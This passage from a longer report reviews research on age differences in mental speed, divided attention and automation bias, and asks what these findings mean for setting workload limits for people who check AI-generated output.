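- **Drift rate (v)** is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up on average. It is the model's measure of mental speed.
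- **Boundary separation (a)** is how much evidence the person requires before responding. A cautious person has a larger a.
- **Non-decision time** is the time spent on everything else, mainly taking in the item and pressing the key.

If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, and the noise has its standard size of 1, the probability of a correct response is

1 / (1 + exp(−av))

and the average time to decide, leaving out non-decision time, is

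(a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

The table uses invented values to show what happens when someone becomes more cautious, slower at collecting evidence, or both.

| | v | a | Correct | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.25 s |
| More cautious | 2.0 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.34 s |
| Slower evidence | 1.6 | 1.2 | 87% | 0.28 s |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.5 | 92% | 0.39 s |

More caution and a lower drift rate both make people slower, but caution makes them more accurate while a lower drift rate makes them less accurate. Someone with both can be exactly as accurate as before, but here they take 56% longer to decide. A test that measured only response times would show slowing in all three cases, but not that the person who only became more cautious now makes fewer mistakes.

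(Boundary separation isn't the same thing as the criterion, c, because it is how much evidence the reviewer wants before giving either answer, not only before calling an output wrong.)

### Does mental speed hold up until 60?

In 2022, von Krause, Radev and Voss applied the model to almost 1.2 million people who had taken an online test of implicit racial bias. They treated the test as a sorting task, in which people pressed a key to put words and pictures into categories. They summarise the results in *Mental speed across the life-span*.

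Average response times got longer from about age 20, as in earlier research. But drift rate rose until about 30, stayed high through middle age, and fell noticeably only after about 60. Before then, responses slowed because people became more cautious from about 20 and their non-decision time increased from about 15. If this is true in general, premise 1 is wrong about the mental speed of most people of working age.

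Von Krause and colleagues acknowledge that they used one task and compared different people at each age. Two outside researchers raised further points in Medical Xpress' *Human brain doesn't slow down until after 60* (2022). David Madden, a psychologist at Duke University, said the age pattern may depend on how much a task demands of perception and attention, so researchers should test several kinds of task. Malaz Boustani, who studies the aging brain, said the study couldn't distinguish normal aging after 60 from the early effects of diseases such as Alzheimer's. If some participants did have early disease, the results for healthy people would, if anything, be better than those reported.

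Madden's objection is more serious, because results do vary by task. Theisen and colleagues had already combined 25 samples that compared adults averaging about 21 with adults averaging about 70. They found these differences, where a positive number means that the older group had the higher value (the effect size here, g, is close to d):

| | Difference, g |
|---|---|
| Drift rate, perception tasks | −0.61 |
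| Drift rate, memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift rate, deciding whether letters form a word | +0.62 |
| Boundary separation, all tasks | +0.73 |
| Non-decision time, all tasks | +1.67 |

Older adults collected evidence more slowly than younger adults in perception and memory tasks but faster in word tasks. Signs of publication bias make the exact sizes of these differences uncertain.

Newer studies disagree about whether drift rate falls with age. Sanches, Cryns and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort*, tested healthy people aged 53 to 95. Older participants had lower drift rates in an emotion-recognition task and a memory task, but the correlations were weak (−0.19 and −0.18). In a task that involved choosing between money now and more money later, the correlation was even weaker and could easily be due to chance. They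 also cite a 2025 study by Kelber and colleagues of 1,800 people aged 21 to 80, in which drift rate fell with age. By contrast, *Age-related fornix decline predicts conservative response strategy-based slowing in perceptual decision-making* found no age difference in drift rate and attributed older adults' slowness mainly to caution.

Estimating drift rate from behaviour alone can also miss age differences. *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making* (Udoratina, Maksimenko and Gordleeva, 2026) describes a study in which the usual model found no age difference in drift rate on a task about the direction of moving dots. When the researchers set the boundary from brain recordings instead of estimating it from responses, the older adults had lower drift rates. The usual model could have missed an age difference in the data from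 1.2 million people too, although one study of moving dots is thin evidence that it did.

Some kinds of mental speed probably do decline before 60, but by less than response times suggest. How much this matters to a reviewer depends on the source of the slowness. The largest age difference in the table is in non-decision time. Part of this is the time taken to press the key, a fraction of a second per output, which is irrelevant to a three-minute review. Taking in what is on the screen more slowly would matter more, because the delay would recur with every line.

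A cautious reviewer who sets their own pace should clear fewer outputs and miss fewer errors. Under a strict quota, they have to decide on less evidence or leave work unfinished. Udoratina and colleagues note that older adults are less flexible in adjusting how much evidence they require when demands for speed and accuracy change. A sudden rise in review volume might therefore be harder on them than a steady high volume, though the experiments behind the finding on flexibility used simple perceptual choices.

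### Why following the same people gives smaller declines

Nearly all of these figures come from comparing different people of different ages. Studies that follow the same people usually find that decline is smaller and starts later. Salthouse's 2019 study can show why, because it estimated the change in processing speed in three ways, each in standard deviations per year.

| Age range | Same people, tested three times | Different people of different ages | Same birth cohort, each person tested once |
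|---|---|---|---|
| 25–45 | 0.000 | −0.028 | −0.042 |
| 65–85 | −0.024 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

People aged 25 to 45 who were tested repeatedly showed no decline, but the other two methods imply a loss of 0.28 to 0.42 standard deviations over ten years.

Practice explains the discrepancy better than differences between generations do, because the repeatedly tested people differ from the others in having seen the test before. If generational differences were the cause, the decline should shrink when researchers look within one birth cohort, but it does not shrink, and in the younger age range it gets larger.

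We can estimate the size of the practice effect. Those people took their three tests over an average of 5.9 years. At −0.042 standard deviations a year, a person aged 25 to 45 would lose about 0.25 over that period. The measured change was zero, so practice must have added about 0.25. For ages 65 to 85, the expected loss is 0.28 and the measured loss was 0.14, which implies that practice added 0.14. These gains are enough to hide the whole decline in younger adults but only half of it in older ones, which helps explain why repeated testing so often suggests that decline starts late.

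This reasoning assumes that the people recruited in different years were alike. Salthouse adjusted for estimated IQ, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The study measured memory for word pairs and stories, not working memory, so the table doesn't show how much decline in working memory is hidden by practice.

Other studies differ on when decline begins. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak of working memory at 34, with a steep decline only after about 75. *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations* found that working memory and information processing stayed level or rose through adulthood in the Young Finns Study. But *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled repeated tests of 14,389 adults from three cohorts, found that abilities such as attention and executive function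 declined from the early 30s. These studies used different tests, and the BBC data show that the choice of test can matter as much as the choice of method.

### The people in these studies are mostly older than reviewers

In laboratory research, "older adults" are usually retired. In the slanted-line experiment, they were 64 to 87 years old and averaged 74, while the younger group were university students who averaged 21. The older groups in the diffusion-model meta-analysis averaged 70. Sanches and colleagues recruited people aged 53 and over, but only 12 of the 171 who did their memory task were under 65.

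A laboratory would compare people in their early 20s with people in their early 70s, but an organisation is more likely to compare reviewers in their early 30s with reviewers in their late 50s. The table shows both gaps in standard deviations, calculated from the same tests in the BBC and WAIS-5 data. The first column of figures gives the laboratory comparison. The second compares ages 31–35 with 56–60 in the BBC data, and 30–34 with 55–64 in the WAIS-5.

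| Test | Typical laboratory ages | Typical working ages |
|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns (BBC) | 1.53 | 0.81 |
| Sentence span (BBC) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Digit span (BBC) | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Processing speed (WAIS-5) | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Working memory (WAIS-5) | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The gap at working ages is smaller than the laboratory gap on every test. On sentence span, the test most like reviewing, it is less than a third as large. The 2-back effect of 0.97 is therefore not an estimate of the difference between a 33-year-old reviewer and a 58-year-old one. The gap shrinks least on the WAIS-5 working memory score, but that result comes from much smaller groups.

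Among working people, premise 1 is strongest for processing speed. A gap of 0.63 standard deviations is substantial, even if part of it comes from caution and slower hand movements. The laboratory figures are a better guide for reviewers who work past 70, because these reviewers are closer in age to the laboratory groups.

### A reviewer who is 20% slower

A difference in test scores doesn't tell us how many errors a reviewer will miss. To get some idea, we can put a slower reviewer into the random-search model from the previous section. There a reviewer catches 80% of errors in three minutes, which makes the time constant T about 1.86 minutes. Suppose an older reviewer takes 20% longer to search the same material, so that T is 2.24. (The 20% is an assumption. None of the studies above timed people of different ages reviewing AI output.)

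| Minutes per output | Errors caught, usual speed | Errors caught, 20% slower | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 42% | 36% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 66% | 59% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 74% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 93% | 89% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.7 |

At three minutes per output, the slower reviewer catches 74% of errors instead of 80%. If six of the day's 120 outputs are wrong, that reviewer misses about 1.6 of them instead of 1.2, or about two more each working week. At ten minutes the gap nearly disappears, but a reviewer with 360 minutes a day could check only 36 outputs.

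The gap between the older and younger reviewer is largest when they have about two minutes, and it shrinks with more or less time. With plenty of time, both find almost everything. With half a minute, both miss more than three quarters of the errors, and slightly cutting the older reviewer's queue would not fix the main problem, which is that both have too little time. An organisation that rushes everyone this much might see little difference between its older and younger reviewers and wrongly conclude that the workload was fine.

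The model covers only the limited-time mechanism. In it, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. If a reviewer misremembers the total from page two and so believes it matches the total on page five, seven more minutes on the rest of the report won't reveal the mistake. For errors of this kind, the gap at ten minutes could be larger than the table shows.

In the model, both reviewers also have the same amount of material to search, although knowledge can shorten a search. A reviewer who is 20% slower but has one sixth less material to search takes as long as before, and catches 80% of errors in three minutes.

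## Divided attention across adult life

Part of Premise 1 is that the ability to divide attention falls with age. In 1977 the psychologist Fergus Craik counted this among the clearest findings in research on aging. But Somberg and Salthouse argued in *Divided Attention Abilities in Young and Old Adults* (1982) that most of the evidence was inconclusive, because older adults were usually slower even when doing one task at a time.

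### Slow at each task, or bad at combining them

A second task can delay older adults more than younger adults even if aging does not specifically impair divided attention. Suppose younger adults take 600 milliseconds to respond when they do a task alone and 750 when they do a second task as well, while older adults take 900 and 1,125. The second task adds 150 milliseconds for the younger group and 225 for the older group, but both groups slow down by 25%. If aging makes every mental step take one and a half times as long, including the steps needed to do two tasks at once, then general slowing, which tests of processing speed already measure, would explain the older group's larger delay.

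This affects how an organisation sets workload limits. In the earlier example, one reviewer can check 120 outputs a day and another, who is 20% slower, can check 100. If a second task adds 25% to the time each needs, they can check 96 and 80. Both lose a fifth of their capacity, so an organisation that knows how fast each works alone can apply the same reduction to both. If the second task added 40% to the slower reviewer's time, that reviewer could check only 71, and the organisation would also need to measure how much the second task slows each reviewer.

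Somberg and Salthouse made this comparison with 16 adults averaging 19 years old and 16 averaging 69. With one hand, people typed a seven-digit number over and over. With the other, they pressed a button when they heard a tone. These are the average times in milliseconds:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the tone, alone | 231 | 260 |
| Responding to the tone while typing | 401 | 509 |
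| Typing each digit, alone | 254 | 403 |
| Typing each digit while listening for the tone | 281 | 450 |

Averaged over the two tasks, doing both at once slowed younger adults by 98 milliseconds and older adults by 146. As a proportion of the time they took on the tasks separately, the slowing was 0.41 and 0.44, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But the near-equal proportions depend on averaging the two tasks. On the tone task, the group averages increased by 74% for younger adults and 96% for older adults. On typing, they increased by 11% and 12%. The older group's slow typing raised their overall baseline, which makes their combined increase look smaller in proportion. Somberg and Salthouse had a good reason to combine the tasks, since a person can do better on one by neglecting the other, but the older group's proportional increase wasn't smaller on either task.

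Researchers can also estimate general slowing and remove it. In *Response-code conflict in dual-task interference and its modulation by age*, older adults' average time in each condition was roughly 1.87 times the younger adults' time, minus 315 milliseconds. The researchers used this formula to convert younger adults' times into those of a generally slower person. After the conversion, doing two tasks at once added 85 milliseconds to younger adults' times and 107 to older adults' times, and the difference was no longer significant. The correction may also remove part of a real problem with dividing attention, because the researchers fitted the formula to the dual-task conditions as well as the single-task ones.

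### Titration

Another solution is titration, in which researchers adjust each task's difficulty for each person before combining the tasks, so that everyone does about equally well on each task alone.

In another experiment, Somberg and Salthouse briefly showed people two sets of shapes at once. People had to say, for each set, whether one of its shapes had a small extra line. They first adjusted the display time for each person until that person was right 80% to 90% of the time when judging only one set. Younger adults needed 428 milliseconds on average and older adults 644.

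Everyone then judged both sets, for payments that sometimes favoured one set and sometimes the other. People who divide their attention equally well may still choose to divide it differently, so a single measurement can make someone who concentrates on one set look worse than someone who splits their effort evenly. Measuring each person under several payment schemes lets researchers draw a curve of how much accuracy that person gives up on one set to gain accuracy on the other.

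The researchers then measured how far each curve fell short of full accuracy on both sets. On their scale, 0 means no loss from dividing attention, and 0.5 means accuracy on one set falls steadily as accuracy on the other rises. Both age groups averaged 0.47, so dividing attention reduced accuracy no more for older adults than for younger ones.

Many later studies tested whether people can remember something while doing other mental work. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jaroslawska and Rhodes statistically combined the results of such studies and found that a second task generally harmed older adults' memory more than younger adults'. But the difference was close to zero in studies that used titration, according to *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* (Forsberg, Belletier and colleagues, 2026).

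Matching task difficulty to each person's ability doesn't always remove the age difference in divided attention. In *Storage and processing in working memory*, Rhodes, Jaroslawska and colleagues (2019) set the difficulty of two tasks individually for 164 people aged 18 to 81, then asked them to remember a series of letters while checking whether sums were correct. Checking sums made people worse at remembering the letters, and this loss grew with age. Remembering the letters had no comparable general effect on checking the sums.

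Rhodes and colleagues also varied which task paid more. Participants of all ages shifted their effort towards the better-paid task to a similar extent, so poor prioritising doesn't seem to explain the older participants' larger memory loss. If this carries over to reviewing, older reviewers should be able to follow an instruction to put high-risk outputs first.

In *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?* (Jaroslawska, Rhodes and colleagues, 2020), 119 younger and older adults remembered letters while making quick decisions about words or drawings. They judged either whether the item was living or manufactured, or whether it appeared above or below the middle of the screen. The age gap in memory was much larger when people also had to make decisions, even with the difficulty adjusted to each person's ability. The age gap in the decisions themselves seemed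 smaller when they depended on meaning than when they depended on position.

Jaroslawska and colleagues also cite research in which older adults handled two tasks better than younger adults when one was recognising words, but not when it was judging the width of a box. Lifelong practice with words may reduce the effort of recognising them. An older reviewer may therefore have less trouble with a second task while reading text than while judging positions or shapes in an image.

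More time may not remove the extra loss. Forsberg and colleagues describe a follow-up in which people aged 67 to 80 had longer to memorise the items or to do the other task, but the larger drop in performance from doing both tasks remained. If reviewers have a similar problem, removing the second task should help more than giving them fewer items to review. However, reviewers can usually look back at a draft, whereas the letters in these experiments disappeared.

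An experiment without titration may better predict performance at work, because workplaces don't adjust task difficulty to each reviewer's ability. A hospital, for example, doesn't give easier scans to radiologists who find scans difficult. Titration helps explain why one reviewer does worse than another, because it tests whether combining tasks adds a problem beyond any difficulty with each task alone.

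### Doing two tasks together and switching between them

In 2003, Verhaeghen, Steitz, Sliwinski and Cerella published a meta-analysis of aging and dual-task performance. They found that a second task added a roughly fixed amount of time instead of slowing the first by a fixed percentage, and that this amount was larger for older adults.

An additive delay would matter little if it occurred once in a three-minute review. If the second task adds 150 milliseconds to a response that normally takes 600, the response takes 25% longer, but 150 milliseconds is less than 0.1% of three minutes. The delay could become important if the reviewer had to handle the second task repeatedly, as when messages keep arriving. Even then, finding the right place in the draft again could easily take longer than the delay measured in the laboratory.

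In *Aging and Executive Control*, Verhaeghen (2011) examined whether older adults did worse on a wider range of attention tasks than their general slowing would predict. They didn't on most tasks that involve ignoring something, such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. They did do worse than predicted when reading text with distracting words mixed in, which could matter to someone reviewing a cluttered page.

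He did find specific age deficits in doing two tasks at once and in keeping two sets of rules ready. Imagine a person who sorts cards by colour for a while, then by shape, and then receives a mixed pile with an instruction on each card. Two costs can arise with the mixed pile:

- **Global cost.** The person is slower throughout the mixed pile than when sorting by one rule only, because both rules have to stay available.
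- **Local cost.** Within the mixed pile, the person is slower on a card that needs a different rule from the card before.

Verhaeghen found a specific age deficit in the global cost but not in the local cost. So older reviewers may have more trouble with a mix of output types than with each switch between them. A reviewer who checks invoices against one set of criteria and medical letters against another could do all the invoices first. Sorting the queue this way might help older reviewers more than younger ones, without reducing how much anyone reviews.

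The evidence on task switching is less settled than these results suggest. *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging* notes that meta-analyses have produced mixed findings.

Verhaeghen also tested whether such attention problems explained older adults' lower scores on tests of reasoning, spatial ability and memory for events. The attention problems explained nothing beyond what speed and working memory already explained. Reviewing AI output wasn't one of the tests, but if it is similar, treating divided attention as a separate cause of missed errors could count some of the same decline twice.

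### Does the cost keep growing after 35?

A comparison of students with retired people can't show when in adult life a difference appears. Forsberg and colleagues tested 539 people aged 15 to 90, most of them online and unsupervised. Scientists with competing theories of working memory designed the study together.

People saw six or seven letters, one per second, waited ten seconds, and then typed the letters in order. In a separate task, they judged whether a bar would fit through the gap between two boxes, making as many judgments as they could in ten seconds. In the dual-task condition, they made these judgments during the ten-second wait, while remembering the letters.

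The table gives average scores. The last column, calculated from the group averages, is the percentage drop in correct judgments when people also had to remember letters.

| Age | People | Letters recalled, memory task alone | Letters recalled, both tasks | Correct judgments, alone | Correct judgments, both tasks | Drop in judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 132 | 74% | 74% | 8.2 | 7.7 | 6% |
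| 25–34 | 64 | 77% | 77% | 8.1 | 7.7 | 5% |
| 35–44 | 37 | 78% | 74% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 45–54 | 49 | 70% | 64% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 11% |
| 55–64 | 86 | 67% | 61% | 6.5 | 5.7 | 12% |
| 65–74 | 129 | 66% | 60% | 6.1 | 5.2 | 15% |
| 75–90 | 42 | 60% | 56% | 5.4 | 4.3 | 20% |

The second task didn't reduce the average number of letters recalled by people under 35. It reduced recall by 4 percentage points in people aged 35 to 44, and by between 4 and 6 points in the older groups. The number of judgments people made on the single task kept falling with age.

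Forsberg and colleagues compared each age group with everyone older, using a combined measure of how much performance on two tasks dropped when people did them at the same time. Judging by the Bayes factors, the data were more than 1,000 times as likely if people aged 25 to 34 differed from everyone older than if they didn't. For the 35–44 group and each later group, the data were four to seven times as likely if there was no difference from everyone older. The pattern held for both absolute and proportional drops, and it remained when the researchers excluded people with near-top scores on either task alone.

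The study supports premise 1, but not in the way the argument requires. 60-year-olds had a higher dual-task cost than 30-year-olds, but about the same as 40-year-olds. An organisation that lowered its limits on this basis would have to lower them for reviewers in their 40s too.

The age of 35 isn't an exact boundary, partly because only 37 people were between 35 and 44. The plateau is also less certain in old age. The researchers compared people aged 35 to 44 with all 306 older people, but only 42 of those were 75 or over, so a late rise would have had little effect on the result. The drop in judgments was larger in the oldest group, at 20%. When the researchers compared this percentage drop between people aged 65 to 74 and those 75 or over, the data favoured no difference by only about three to one.

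The study didn't use titration, which Forsberg and colleagues give as a limitation. This probably makes the plateau more surprising, because fixed difficulty usually makes the drop in performance from dividing attention look larger in older people. But fixed difficulty could also explain the youngest groups' advantage, if six or seven letters left only them with capacity to spare. The study was also cross-sectional, and its participants were volunteers, 78% of them women.

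Much of the slowdown on the judgment task came at the first judgment. Averaged over all ages, the first judgment took 0.95 seconds when people did only that task and 1.74 seconds when they had just memorised letters. The second took 0.75 and 0.89 seconds, respectively. People seem to have needed time to switch from the memory task before they could begin judging. A reviewer who memorises a figure in a draft and then turns to the source may have a similar delay, though it would usually be short compared with the review.

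Another test in the same study was closer to reading a report. People remembered digits while deciding whether sentences such as "Chairs are liquid" were true. The average highest level they reached was 5.0 at ages 25 to 34, 4.8 at 55 to 64 and 4.7 at 65 to 74. People set their own pace and could pause to rehearse the digits, and the sentences drew on everyday knowledge. But the test was a crude measure because it ended soon after people began forgetting digits. In the BBC's larger sentence-span test, scores did decline by the late 50s.

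### Evidence for a later rise

Murie-Fernández, Mimentza Larrinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Task Performance as a Potential Digital Biomarker of Aging*, found a different pattern in 400 people aged 18 to 94. Participants used a mouse with one hand to hit a ball on the screen as often as possible in a minute, and marked sums as true or false with the other. The percentages below are the average loss in performance from doing both at once.

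| Age | Loss on the mouse task | Loss on the sums | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| 30–39 | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| 40–49 | 35% | 23% | 29% |
| 50–59 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| 60–69 | 50% | 36% | 43% |
| 70–79 | 56% | 47% | 51% |
| 80 and over | 64% | 62% | 63% |

The loss here does not jump in the late 30s, and it rises steeply after 60. Between people in their 30s and 50s, the loss differs by 0.80 standard deviations on the mouse task but only 0.32 on the sums. Reviewing requires little fast, precise aiming, so the sums are the better guide to reviewing ability.

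Several features of the study could exaggerate the later rise. All participants took the test at the same level of difficulty. The researchers didn't record education or computer and mouse use, and they recruited through friends, relatives and a neurology department. The lead author also co-founded the company behind the test. Still, 63% against 28% is a large difference, and Forsberg's study doesn't rule out a rise in people over 75.

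The two studies' results are fairly similar for most reviewers of working age. In both, the loss on the mental tasks changes little between the early 40s and late 50s. The results differ more for people in their late 60s and early 70s. In one study, their loss was much larger than that of people in their 40s, and in the other it was about the same.

Many other studies have people walk while doing mental work. *Verbal fluency dual-tasks show greater age-related cognitive-motor interference* combined 22 studies and found that walking speed dropped slightly more in older adults than in younger ones (g = −0.26). This is relevant to falls but is little guide to how people review work at a desk.

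### Practice

A reviewer may handle the same combination of tasks every working day, while most people in these experiments are new to the tasks they are given. *Can Practice Overcome Age-Related Differences in the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (Maquestiaux, Hartley and Bertsch, 2004) reviewed a small set of earlier studies and found that practice usually made older people better at doing more than one task. Younger people also improve, so the age gap doesn't necessarily close.

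Their own experiment measured how people respond when a second signal closely follows a first. People named the pitch of a tone aloud and then pressed a key for a character on the screen. If the character appears very soon after the tone, people usually respond to it late. One explanation is that people can choose only one response at a time, so they must choose their response to the tone before they can choose their response to the character.

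In earlier research on younger adults, practice shortened this wait from 353 milliseconds in the first session to 40 in the eighteenth. When Maquestiaux and colleagues gave six younger and six older adults seven blocks of practice over four days, the age gap grew. The wait became shorter only in the older group when they replaced one of the tasks with a simpler one.

These results suggest that older adults perform much worse when they have to switch between tasks, and that the size of this drop depends more on how complex the tasks are than on how much people have practised. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 12 participants and the younger adults had about four more years of education. Four days of practice also can't show what several years in a job would do. Still, simplifying the second task looks like a more reliable way to help older reviewers than adding a few training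 sessions.

### Which reviews divide attention

The evidence in this section applies much more to some kinds of review than to others. The right-hand column is a judgment about the work, not a measurement.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer has to combine | Divided attention |
|---|---|---|
| One draft with its source beside it | Very little, since the reviewer can read, compare and decide in turn | Low |
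| One draft with its source on other screens | Remembering a detail while searching for its match | Some |
| A queue that mixes different kinds of output | Keeping several sets of criteria ready | Some |
| A draft reviewed with a chatbot's help | Following the draft, the question and the chatbot's answer | Some to high |
| Several agents running at once | Judging one agent's work while keeping track of the others | High |
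| Monitoring an automated system alongside another job | Watching for a fault while doing something else | High |

When a doctor checks one reply against a record on the same screen, a larger drop in performance from doing two tasks at once should rarely cause a missed error. The effect on chatbot-assisted review is less clear. In the experiment by White and colleagues, the chatbot took up some of the students' attention, but too few participants were over 30 to show whether it would take up more of an older reviewer's.

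A daily limit on outputs leaves out much of the difficulty a developer faces in supervising five agents. Checking 50 outputs that arrive unpredictably from agents that are still working is harder than checking 50 one after another, even if the reviewer has the same total time. Limiting how many agents run at once would reduce what the developer has to keep in mind. Displaying each agent's task, permissions and last decision would also help, because the developer could look these up instead of remembering them.

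## Older and younger adults supervising automated systems

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared how older and younger adults supervise automated systems that sometimes fail. People in the divided-attention experiments did all the work themselves, whereas a reviewer checks a machine's work and can miss an error by trusting the machine. The supervision experiments are closer to reviewing AI output than tests of memory and speed are, although most used simulated flights, pill reminders or taxi dispatching.

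### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias includes both accepting a system's output despite evidence against it and overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A radiologist makes a commission error by signing a draft that reports bleeding where the scan shows none, and an omission error by not looking for a bleed that the AI system overlooked. Both are misses, because the radiologist accepts a wrong draft.

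According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency vary, but they generally describe someone who monitors an automated system less than they should and performs worse as a result. A complacent radiologist, for example, doesn't open the scan. Automation bias can occur even when the radiologist does check, because they may see something that doesn't fit and sign the draft anyway.

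Complacency makes a reviewer look more lenient, and it also lowers measured sensitivity. Reviewer A, from the first section, catches 80% of wrong outputs and flags 2% of correct ones. If A starts accepting every second draft unread, A's catch rate falls to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, which changes d′ from 2.90 to 2.07 and c from 0.61 to 1.29. A manager might conclude from the lower d′ that A has become worse at telling wrong drafts from right ones, but A still judges the drafts A reads as well as before. The manager could detect the skipped drafts by checking a log of which sources A opened.

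Experiments usually measure how much people depend on an automated aid by having it give wrong advice on a fixed share of trials, often one in five. People who depend heavily on the aid do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong.

### Why researchers expected older adults to depend more on automation

Ho, Kiff and colleagues explain in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* how lower working memory could lead to more dependence on automation. Suppose an automated reminder tells a patient to take two pills when the right dose is one. To notice the error, the patient must remember the prescription or look it up, and looking it up adds another task to whatever they are already doing. If they are overloaded, it is easier to follow the reminder, which is usually right.

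People also have to remember past failures to know how far to trust a system. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched three machines that produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. With experience, younger adults began checking the worst machine more often, but older adults did not. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* adds that lower working memory may make it harder to think of an alternative after noticing a failure.

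But lower working memory could also make people check more, because someone who forgets a value has to look at it again. In a simulation of medication management that Ho and colleagues summarise, older adults tended to monitor the automated reminders more than younger adults did, but they were also more likely to miss a dose when the system failed to remind them and to take a wrong dose when it told them to. These errors happened often even when the system was right only 67.5% of the time. Because the older adults did check, a log of the sources they opened would not have revealed the problem.

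The theory applies less well to a doctor who can see the draft and the patient's record together, and so has less to remember.

### Older adults missed more failures when they had several tasks

Vincenzi and Mouloua (1998), in *Monitoring automation failures*, tested 24 adults on a modified NASA flight simulation. Participants did tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while monitoring a third task that a computer performed. How well they monitored the computer differed significantly by age. Ho and colleagues report that both age groups were worse at detecting failures when the automation was highly reliable, and that older adults detected fewer than younger adults.

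Earlier experiments in which people had only one or two tasks had found no age difference. Ho and colleagues conclude that age differences in dependence appear only under high workload, which is close to premise 3. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in more than workload. Participants' own workload ratings are also inconclusive, since older adults gave higher ratings than younger adults in the medication simulation but not in the flight simulation.

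In *Type of automation failure* (2004), older and younger participants trusted an automated aid about equally but differed in how much they relied on it. The thesis attributes this to differences in perceived workload.

### Later experiments found no age difference in accuracy

Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested 40 students averaging 18 years old and 42 adults averaging 70. Participants saw a map of three friendly and three enemy units and had to find the friendly and enemy unit closest to each other. An aid listed the distances for either all nine pairs or only the three it ranked best, and it was wrong on one trial in five. Participants also watched for a particular call sign in a panel that changed every five seconds.

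| Share of correct choices | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| All nine pairs, aid right | 63% | 62% |
| All nine pairs, aid wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Best three pairs, aid right | 80% | 73% |
| Best three pairs, aid wrong | 44% | 44% |

Both groups' accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when the longer list was wrong. When the shorter list was wrong, it fell by 36 points for the younger group and 29 for the older. These results don't suggest that older adults depended more on the aid, although they scored much lower on a working memory test (23 out of 75, compared with 38 for younger adults). After Leidheiser accounted for age, working memory explained only another 1.3% of the variation in dependence on the shorter list.

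The experiment could still have missed a difference that matters. On trials where the shorter list was wrong, individual scores varied so much that the 95% margin of error on the age difference is about 14 percentage points either way. In the earlier model of a reviewer who is 20% slower, the gap in errors caught was at most about 7 points.

*The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) also varied the workload. 43 students and 40 older adults with an average age of 72 matched taxis with customers while watching for a call sign. The screen showed either three taxis and three customers (nine possible pairs) or six of each (36 pairs). The aid gave an unordered list of distances, its three best matches or a single recommendation, and was wrong on one trial in five.

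The fuller screen made people less accurate, but the age groups did not differ significantly, and workload did not affect one group significantly more than the other. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing premise 3, and it doesn't support the premise. But Textor planned the sample size to detect only a large effect. The fuller screen also made each decision harder without giving people more decisions to make in the same time, so it resembles a longer draft more than a longer queue.

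With three taxis and three customers, accuracy depended on how much of the work the aid did. These figures combine both age groups:

| Type of help | Correct when aid right | Correct when aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | 69% | 73% |
| Three best matches | 78% | 75% |
| Single recommendation | 88% | 64% |

The single recommendation helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a higher degree of automation does more harm when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. The pattern disappeared on the fuller screen, possibly because the task had become too difficult. An AI draft is more like the single recommendation than the list, which would be a reason for concern about reviewers of any age.

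Participants rated their workload almost the same for both screens. On average, younger adults rated it 51 out of 100 for the easier screen and 50 for the harder one, while older adults rated it 55 and 54. Like the students who used a chatbot in the experiment by White and colleagues, they didn't report the extra difficulty that showed in their performance. Asking reviewers whether they have too much to do may therefore not be a reliable way to find out when they are missing more errors.

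### The older groups were much slower

Two groups can be equally accurate but have different workload limits if one takes longer per decision. In Leidheiser's experiment, younger adults averaged 5.3 seconds per decision and older adults 10.2. In Textor's, the averages were 5.5 and 9.2 seconds when the aid was right. At those speeds, the older groups would make 53% and 59% as many decisions in an hour as the younger groups.

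Both experiments gave older adults more time. Leidheiser allowed older adults 20 seconds per decision and younger adults 10, while Textor allowed 20 and 13. When Leidheiser's aid listed all nine pairs, older adults averaged about 10.7 seconds, which was longer than the younger group's time limit. Under that limit, they would have run out of time on many decisions. The two experiments show that older adults can match younger adults' accuracy when they have more time, which is compatible with older adults needing a lower workload limit.

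Someone checking AI drafts is unlikely to slow down by nearly half, though. These experiments compared students with people around 70, and processing speed differs much less between reviewers in their 30s and those in their late 50s. Participants could also take longer without any penalty, and slow hand movements matter more in a five-second decision than in a three-minute review.

Older adults may also have protected their accuracy by neglecting the call signs. In one of Textor's easier conditions, older adults responded correctly to 53% of call signs and younger adults to 66%. A reviewer who did the same might keep catching errors in drafts but leave messages from colleagues unanswered. If the messages were warnings from other AI agents, answering them could be more important than checking the drafts.

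### Working memory among older adults

If lower working memory makes people depend on automation, older adults with good working memory should cope better when it fails, but the evidence for this is mixed.

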